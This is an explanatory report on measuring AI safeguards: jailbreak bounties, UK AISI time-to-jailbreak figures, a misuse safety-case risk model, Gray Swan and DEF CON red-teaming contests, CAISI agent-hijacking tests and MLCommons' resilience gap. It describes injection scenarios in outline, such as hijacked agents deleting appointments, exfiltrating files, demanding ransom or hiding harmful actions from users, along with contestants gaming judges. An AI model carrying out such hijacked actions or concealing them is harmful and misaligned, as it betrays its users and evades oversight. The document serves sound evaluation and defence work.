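An employee who pastes a supplier's email into a chat and asks for a summary would be exposed in this way. The model has to recognize that someone else wrote part of the user's message. Probes that inspect tool results may not help, because the text didn't come from a tool. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. That is accurate for web pages and tools but could mislead a company whose staff mostly paste text into chats.

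Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Fable 5.1's rates aren't a reliable estimate of Fable 5.2's, because even closely related Claude models have differed severalfold on the same test.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

When someone asks for help making weapons, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, as in a prompt injection. The most serious failure is then a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions, because building a weapon takes many answers. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen the user's requests and Claude's replies. They are named after a written "constitution" of allowed and blocked kinds of content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

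Anthropic tested an early version of the classifiers through a private bug bounty, which offered invited testers money for finding flaws. To win the full prize, a tester needed a universal jailbreak, a single method that got answers to a whole set of forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the classifiers also blocked many harmless requests and were expensive to run, so Anthropic built a version that refused less. It opened this version to public testing in February 2025, and within days a participant found a universal jailbreak.

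The public demonstration had different participants and less strict classifiers, so the two results don't show which change let the attackers through. Reports of bounty results should therefore include the over-refusal rate.

Anthropic's successor system, from early 2026, uses less compute because it screens conversations in stages. A lightweight check runs on every conversation, and only the suspicious ones go to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. A dangerous conversation that the first check misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

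Blocked requests to the Fable models go to an older model, which also makes false alarms less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that these filters sometimes catch harmless requests. They intervened in 5% of sessions at Fable 5's launch, so they wrongly disrupted at most 5% of sessions. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity filters while it worked on reducing false alarms. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

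The advantage of a bounty over a static test set is that it pays for attacks nobody at the company has thought of. Testers also choose where to spend their time, so they may discover that a filter that handles English well fails on some obscure format, which a thousand fixed English prompts would miss. Developers can then fix the flaw and add the successful attack to later tests.

A bounty that nobody wins is harder to interpret. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Attackers can spend far more than 1,000 hours on a public release in its first day. Assuming a constant rate also understates the risk, because attackers share what they learn and improve.

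The size of the prize also matters. A tester who expects a 5% chance of winning $20,000 after 100 hours of work is working for $10 an hour. At that rate, skilled people may stop early or never enter, and someone who does find a jailbreak may prefer to keep or sell it. If no one reports a jailbreak, the system may be strong, the prize may have been too small, or the right people may not have taken part. Publishing the hours worked by experienced testers would help outsiders tell these explanations apart. Including a deliberately weakened version of the system would also help, by checking that the group can find flaws at all.

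Anthropic's system cards of 28 May and 30 June 2026 also have sections on a live bug bounty for prompt injection across several kinds of agent. The corresponding part of September's Fable 5.1 card covers only Shade and the new browser test.

Anthropic publishes less about its repairs than about the attacks. For the browser test, staff checked every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and began work on fixes. The card's prompt-injection section includes no repair times or retests of repaired flaws. A full retest would include a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained against the repaired system.

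## Expert hours to break safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly report how often attacks on their models succeed. The UK AI Security Institute also reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested, so recording only whether they succeeded would give the institute little information.

### A government team without regulatory power

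The British government announced the institute in November 2023. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has £360 million in government funding and about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

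Xander Davies leads the red team, which attacks the safeguards that companies put on their models. When the newspaper visited in May 2026, four experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but answered after their software sent it thousands of prompts.

The team depends on companies for access. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The institute can't block a release, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. Even so, in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos.

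For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its safety policies and the reasoning of the model that screens conversations. The testers could also see in real time how OpenAI's filters classified each attempt. They reported the jailbreaks they found, OpenAI changed the system, and the testers attacked it again.

This cycle doesn't always finish before the public gets the model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

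### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert takes to develop a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with forbidden requests about biology. The expert time required was 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

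The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack that broke the earlier system, but had to spend seven hours developing a new attack to break the later one. Stopping the public attacks is useful, since a novice would probably try those first. But the difference in times doesn't mean that every attacker would take 40 times as long to break the later system.

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute names neither system, so outsiders can't tell whether one company made both. This matters because results differ a lot between companies. Davies (2025) said in a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

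The differences between subjects are even larger. The team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against harmful biology requests and about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests.

| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biology | 10 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Later system, released six months afterwards | Biology | Over 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
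| One model, tested on two subjects | Biology | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Hacking | Often "within hours" | OpenAI |

The tests covered different subjects, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that safeguards have got worse since the seven-hour result. Six hours may be a big improvement for hacking, given how quickly the team broke one model's safeguards outside biology in 2025, but no published test of an older model on the same hacking requests confirms this.

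A company's own search for jailbreaks may be weak evidence that its safeguards will hold, as GPT-5.6 illustrates. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best attack it found, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and OpenAI's fixes cut that to zero. Yet the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Before launch, OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

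OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the September model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests against adaptive attackers count attempts, so the results cannot be converted into expert hours.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes the longer times mainly to companies' work on safeguards. It also suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. Hacking is harder to guard against, since people who repair software need much of the same help as people who attack it.

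### From hours to a safety case

Seven hours is a strong barrier only if the people who want to do harm would give up sooner. The institute's principles for safeguard evaluation, published in February 2025, set out five steps for arguing that safeguards are strong enough. A developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and assembles all this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

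*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. Its co-authors include Davies and two colleagues from the institute. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means at least two weeks' work towards a large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of requests that such a novice would make. Each red-team member then tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of answers each member has obtained against the hours spent. Unlike a single time to jailbreak, this curve distinguishes a safeguard that fails completely after seven hours from one that takes another hour to break for every question.

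Banning accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their clocks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t) by making the same progress take longer:

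p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

A novice using an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those r requests past the safeguards. For example, 60 requests at three a day take 20 days. If the safeguards add 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 50 days as after 20 days with an unprotected model. A novice who would give up after 40 days would not reach that chance of success.

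The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant to get the risk the assistant adds. Only E(r) comes from the red team. Tests of the unprotected model inform Q and its success curve, but experts have to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do. If *a* is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the final figure, even if the red team recorded its hours accurately. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against making every estimate pessimistic, because too many false alarms would burden the developer unnecessarily.

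For the last part of the argument, which is about time to repair, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices needed time to use the answers. A developer that restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

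The safety case is closer to NIST's idea of resilience than an attack success rate is, because it also covers detection and recovery. Its hypothetical developer keeps a red team working after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets. Outsiders could check such an argument only if companies published their detection and repair times.

### Seven hours, spent once

The following invented example shows why a long time to jailbreak may protect against lone novices but not against a shared method. Suppose 1,000 novices want forbidden answers from a model that an expert can jailbreak in seven hours. A novice working alone needs ten times as long, or 70 hours. The novices are willing to spend ten hours on average, and many give up early. If their patience follows an exponential distribution, the share who last 70 hours is

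e^(−70/10) ≈ 0.0009

or about one person in the 1,000.

Now one expert spends seven hours breaking the model and posts the method, which a novice can apply in 15 minutes. The share of users willing to spend that long is e^(−0.25/10), or 97.5%, so about 975 of 1,000 get through. The expert's work comes to about 26 seconds for each user who gets through. The model took seven hours to break in both cases.

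These 975 people have answers but haven't yet done any harm. Suppose each person's project needs 60 days of help from the model. If the developer fixes the vulnerability after 30 days, none of them will have had enough help to finish, but if the fix takes 90 days, everyone who started in the first 30 days can finish.

A repair that stops only the published method gains much less. If the expert can find a variant with another day's work, and starts again after each repair, the model is open for this share of the time:

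repair time ÷ (repair time + search time)

If repairs take 30 days, the novices have help 30/31 of the time, or 97%, and hardly notice the interruptions. If repairs take one day, that share falls to 50%, and the novices need about 120 days to get 60 days of help. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its models on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. The institute expects similar jailbreaks to turn up for GPT-5.6, so the speed and breadth of OpenAI's repairs may matter more than whether the next search takes five hours or eight.

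Novices can also switch to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into it, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The institute found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the best closed models may therefore give society months to prepare, a delay the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

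### How far the hours can be trusted

Davies himself calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". One reason it is rough is that each figure comes from only a few searches. The Trends Report describes the comparison in terms of one expert's time. Suppose each figure came from a single search, and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute of it. A seven-hour search would then be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. The true ratio between the two systems' average times could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600.

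That is probably too pessimistic, since a skilled person's search isn't pure luck. But even under that assumption, ten experts averaging seven hours would narrow the range to about 4 to 15 hours, so a modest number of repeats would help a lot. The institute could also publish the fastest time, because the first person to succeed can share the method with everyone else.

The testers also improve between tests. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If a better team still needs seven hours to break a newer model, that model is harder to break than an older one that took seven hours. Published times also go out of date, because the team might now break the older model in two hours. The institute can't retest the older model with the same people, because they already know how to break it. It would need new experts of similar skill to attack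 both models.

The time to jailbreak also depends on the testers' access, and a criminal wouldn't get the feedback that the institute's testers had on GPT-5.6. If a company gives testers more information with each new model, its safeguards could improve while the time to jailbreak stays the same. A fair comparison would need either the same information for both models or separate times with and without the extra access.

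AI assistance makes expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might spend an hour setting up such a program and leave it running all weekend. Counting only the expert's hour would leave out two days of computing and perhaps months of earlier work on the program. Someone who obtains the finished program needs little skill, so the usual assumption that a novice takes far longer than an expert may no longer hold. The institute would need to report computing time alongside expert hours, and say whether its experts built their tools during the test or beforehand.

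## Public competitions and the US agent-hijacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times depend on a handful of experts. The institute has also sponsored public competitions, where anyone can attack live AI models for prize money and software judges most of the results. Only about 3% of attempts succeed, but contestants have broken every model in the published results, partly because they make so many attempts. Success rates also vary widely between targets, as a small US government test from January 2025 shows.

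### From DEF CON to a permanent arena

An early large contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each person had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model and that the three winners each received a graphics card. The sessions add up to about 1,870 hours, roughly one person's working year, but no participant had long enough to study how a model failed. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) describes the event as a prototype for later ones.

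The 2024 event was more methodical. Participants reported flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

Gray Swan, the security firm whose benchmarks Anthropic uses, held its first contest that autumn. By Gray Swan's count, 631 people made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. The firm then set up the Arena, a permanent website where contestants could spend weeks on a competition and return for the next one.

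### The 2025 agent competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, contestants on the Arena attacked 22 models working as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 simulated scenarios, which the organisers released in four weekly waves. In one scenario, an agent manages medical records and must not show one patient's data to another. In another, contestants had to plant text in an event listing to make a calendar assistant delete its user's appointments. Some of the models weren't yet public, and the site hid the names of all 22.

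Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the $171,800 prize pool. Participants could win prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a target.

With that much money at stake, contestants also looked for weaknesses in the judging. Depending on the scenario, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, three language models voted on whether the attack had succeeded, or both. Contestants could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK institute. In one scenario, contestants had to make an agent write French, which its rules forbade. One contestant got it to repeat "week-end", a French word that looks English, 100 times, and the judges counted this as a success. Zou and colleagues report several such false positives but no overall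 rate. They applied a stricter judge before reusing any of the attacks.

### How 3% of attempts broke every model

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. In an interview with a leading contestant, Gray Swan gives success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% across the models. Yet contestants broke every model in every scenario, most of them many times.

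There were 22 × 44 = 968 combinations of model and scenario. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly, each combination would have received about 1,860 attempts and been broken about 64 times. A combination ten times as hard to break as the average would still have been broken about six times, with only a 0.2% chance of never being broken. Contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly, and at least one model was added late, but there were enough attempts to break even quite difficult targets.

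The result may have been possible without a crowd. The contestant in the interview tied for first place with 924 unique breaks. That is exactly 44 scenarios times 21 models, so the leaders had probably broken everything that counted towards the ranking.

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The combined average was 12.7%, higher than the rate for any single model, so these figures must weight the attempts differently from the 3.4% figure. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is still large enough to matter to anyone whose agent reads outside email.

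Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. A single attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because every attack had already worked on at least one model, so they apply to an attacker who has the collection, not one who starts from nothing. Rerunning attacks is also cheap, as the tests of whether they carried over between models cost about $1,000 in computing.

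### Injections that leave no sign

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect prompt injection and added a requirement that the agent's final reply give the user no hint of the harmful action it had taken. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The prize pool was $40,000.

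An attempt here means one conversation with a model. Contestants looked at the result and chose whether to submit it for judging. They made 67,634 submissions. Dividing the successes by submissions instead of attempts gives a success rate of 12.8%.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked developers to turn off any separate filters, and most models ran without reasoning first. But attackers had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages.

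Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Opus 4.5 in 13. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have hijacked it in about 30 scenarios. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain part of the difference, but Opus 4.5 seems to have been easy to hijack in a few scenarios and very hard in the rest.

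Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see how well they transferred. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A large collection of attacks on weak models may therefore be of little use for judging a strong one. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks in the 2025 competition transferred to other models.

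Many successes also depended on luck. Successful attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, although those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

Gray Swan first ran the injection contest in late 2025 and held five more rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI. In October it launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Another contest, on a wider set of models, ran from 16 to 27 November, and the table's figures for it come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

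| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Success rate by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 22 | 1.47% to 6.49% |
| Indirect injection, first round | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | 13 | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 (2.8%) | 24 ranked | 0.3% to 11.4% |

The tracker reports 26 tested models beside the November totals but ranks only 24, so the totals may include two models without a published rate. It also counts each user message as an attempt, whereas the injection contest counted each conversation as one.

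The overall rate hardly changed, although Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models had become substantially more robust. Both can be true because each contest brought new models, new scenarios and more practised attackers. Contestants could also switch to easier targets when they couldn't break a hard one, which keeps the overall rate up.

### New attacks on an unchanged model

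The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, took a more controlled approach by keeping the model the same and changing the attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The institute started from AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent encounters an injection while working on a legitimate task for its user, and it counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. Staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding more serious attacks, such as running a program from an untrusted website or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

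The best attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The US staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some workspace tasks and tested them on others, so tailoring an attack to the test tasks couldn't inflate its score. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team hadn't used during development.

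Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's older attacks much better than the previous version did, so testing with those attacks alone would have shown a real improvement but missed this weakness.

### Twenty-five tries at five tasks

The institute also ran each attack 25 times for five of the attacker's tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

That is a large increase, but it is much smaller than equal, independent chances would produce. If every try had a 57% chance, the formula for repeated tries gives

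1 − (1 − 0.57)^25 ≈ 0.9999999993

so essentially every attack would have succeeded at least once. About a fifth of the cases held instead. The simplest explanation is a mixture of easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks work 71% of the time in 80% of cases and never in the other 20%. Then the expected results are

one try: 0.80 × 71% ≈ 57%

25 tries: 0.80 × 100% = 80%

The real cases were surely less tidy than this. A target that resists all 25 tries may still be unsafe, since each try could have a success chance of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. The institute repeated the same attack each time, so an attacker who changed tactics between tries might have broken some of the targets that resisted it.

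The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do, but the average success rate of 57% gives each task the same weight. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks rarely succeeded at stealing data in this way, but one success would be far worse than a stray email. Attacks often succeeded at running a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

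A low attack success rate on a complicated task may also mean that the agent was not capable enough to finish it. If so, a more capable model with the same resistance to injection could do more damage.

Results were also uneven in a separate contest in March and April 2026, where entrants submitted programs instead of attacking by hand. The 21 attackers and 20 defenders were all built on the small open model gpt-oss-20b. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives results for the organisers' own attacker and defender, which competed 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never won.

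CAISI has continued to work on hijacking, and released its changes to AgentDojo as *AgentDojo Inspect*. It later evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, found them easier to hijack than leading US models. Attackers could more easily get them to send phishing emails, run malware and give away login details. CAISI also helped analyse the first injection contest, because a competition shows how models hold up against people who keep changing their attacks. NIST has since asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, and Apollo Research was among those that replied.

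### Strengths and limits of a crowd

A competition can find talented people whom a company choosing a red team from CVs could easily miss. Fredrikson told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first injection contest, one person wrote a family of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The labour is also cheap. The prize pools for the spring 2025 contest and the first injection contest each came to about $86 per participant. Participants made an average of roughly 900 attempts each in the spring contest and 585 in the injection contest. Most probably earned much less than $86, because prizes went to the best performers. In the November 2026 figures, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded in any attack. The $86 excludes the organisers' spending on staff, computing and building the scenarios.

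A large number of successful attacks doesn't guarantee variety, however. In the first injection contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so contestants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked, but some were reusing methods that had already succeeded. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives a similar warning based on the PIPETTE study of automated attackers, in which a larger set of attacks didn't produce a better-defended model.

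Contestants also know little about the products companies sell. They attack simulated inboxes and shops, and they don't see the permissions, approval steps and logs around a real agent. They could not have found the outdated component in Microsoft's video service. The October 2026 contest partly fixed this by using the software that runs agents in commercial products. But a contest that ends when the agent takes a harmful action can't measure how quickly a company would notice or recover.

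Secrecy also limits what public competitions can test. Companies can enter unreleased models under false names, but they are less willing to show strangers a model without its safeguards. Gray Swan does some of this testing in private arenas, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements. This protects the company's secrets but gives up open entry, the main advantage of a competition.

It is also hard to keep a crowd involved. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did in 2024, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and he says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep them engaged. The company has added beginner challenges and training certificates. A permanent team can return to a suspicious result a month later, when contestants may have moved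 on to another prize.

This makes it hard to judge how secure a target is when nobody breaks it. Willison (2026) discussed an open challenge in June 2026 in which all 6,000 injection attempts failed. Even if the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.05%, at 95% confidence. Willison also points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

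### Who gets the attacks

After a contest ends, developers can train on the attacks and criminals could use them. Gray Swan controls who sees the attacks from the first injection contest. Its *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* explains that the UK institute and CAISI receive the full set, while each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Gray Swan withholds the rest so that developers can't train on the whole benchmark and then score well on it.

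The public gets the scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, about 1% of the successful attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had failed on every closed model, which makes them safe to publish but of little use for testing a strong model. Outside researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark. A small company that builds agents therefore has to rely on Gray Swan to run the full benchmark, while the big sponsors can train on attacks against their own models.

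Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in this work. Its *Latest News* page advertises Shade, the automated attacker that Anthropic uses, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects AI systems while they run. The firm says Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among its users, and it publishes rankings that include their models. Anthropic proposed the injection contest and commented on its design, and an Anthropic model came first. Hidden model names and automatic checks of the agents' actions make favouritism harder, and CAISI and the UK institute can check the results because they have all the data.

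The developers can use their share of the attacks to improve their models, but neither competition paper reports how many of the attacks still worked afterward.

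## The MLCommons resilience gap

Success rates from Gray Swan's contests are hard to compare because the contests keep changing. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium, runs a more standardised test. It tests a group of models with and without the same set of attacks, and reports the difference in results as a "resilience gap".

In October 2025 the gap averaged 19.8 percentage points on text models, and a year later it averaged 7.6. MLCommons changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge in between, so the drop isn't evidence that models improved.

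### Why MLCommons wanted a standard

MLCommons already had a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which measures how often chatbots give hazardous replies when nobody is trying to get around their safeguards. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, a model can do well on such a test and still fail when attacked. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the jailbreak benchmark, also argues that without good independent measurement, the makers of the most secure systems can't prove their advantage to customers and have little incentive to improve further.

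MLCommons also wants results that auditors can use. Organisations that choose their own attacks test different things, and MLCommons (2026) argues that they struggle to justify their coverage to regulators as a result. Goel and colleagues explain how a company can use the benchmark's records to support its work under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

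Anyone can join the working group behind the benchmark. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participating organisations. Broad membership makes companies more likely to accept the standard, but it also lets some of them help design a test of their own models.

### The same prompt with and without an attack

The definition is simple:

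resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate under attack

AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. For version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons sent 1,200 plain prompts from these categories to each text model. It then rewrote every prompt with each of its attack tactics and sent the rewritten prompts to the same model. The tactics were either template-based or encoding-based. MLCommons left out optimisation-based attacks, which need much more computing power.

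A smaller version tested models that accept images. It used only two attack tactics and 400 prompts in five hazard groups. Each prompt pairs text with a picture, and the hazard appears only when the model combines them, as when a user sends a photo of a bleach container and asks whether to drink it.

A language model judged every reply safe or unsafe, using the same instructions for plain and attacked prompts. MLCommons converted each model's unsafe-response rate into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, by comparing it with the rate of a reference model. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model can give unsafe replies to up to 23.1% of prompts and still earn a "Good".

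### Results from three versions

| Version | Models | Plain prompts | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, text, October 2025 | 39, unnamed | 1,200 | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.8 points |
| 0.5, text and image, October 2025 | 5, unnamed | 400 | 83.25% | 57.98% | 25.3 points |
| 0.7, February 2026 | None | – | – | – | – |
| 1.0, text, October 2026 | 8, named | 264 | 88.92% | 81.35% | 7.6 points |

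Of the 39 text models in version 0.5, 35 received a lower grade under attack than on plain prompts, and none was graded above Good under attack.

Version 0.7 was a method for choosing attacks and had no scores. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team held results back because they hadn't measured how reliably the judge handled each kind of attack. They instead classified attacks by how they work, so that later versions could state what they covered. They warn that without this kind of classification, a model may seem more robust only because the testers changed the attacks.

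In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the first results from the new method. They used 12 attacks but excluded one from the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly. They also dropped images and the specialised-advice category, and replaced the single judge with a group of models. All eight systems tested were open-weight, so the benchmark doesn't cover the leading commercial chatbots. MLCommons left out closed models partly because their terms may forbid such testing and partly to control who keeps the prompts.

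The average gap depends heavily on which models MLCommons tested. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the 2025 result. The overall average was 7.6, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero. If MLCommons had tested five small models and three larger ones, with the same group averages, the overall average would have been about 13 points. The figure for small models is also uncertain because one of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was used to generate and tune the attacks, which may have inflated its gap.

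### A safer model with a larger gap

Suppose four invented models take the test.

| Model | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| B | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| C, refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| D, complies with everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Model A has a larger gap than model B but is safer in both conditions. Under attack, A gives 20 unsafe replies per 100 prompts, while B gives 40. A ratio would also rank A as worse, because its unsafe replies quadruple under attack while B's rise by only a third. Models C and D both have a perfect gap of zero, though one is useless and the other has no safeguards.

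The same thing happened in the October 2025 results. Hate had the largest gap of the 12 hazard categories, at 25.7 points, and sexual content had the smallest, at 6.4. Yet models were safer on hate prompts than on sexual content prompts, both without an attack (88.9% against 59.3%) and under attack (63.2% against 52.9%). The gap for sexual content was small partly because models already did badly without an attack.

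This matters because Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before they release a model. A company with a limit of 12 points would reject A and accept B. It could also bring A under the limit by making it less safe on plain prompts. A release rule needs a minimum safe-response rate under attack, and anyone comparing models needs the gap and both rates, which MLCommons publishes.

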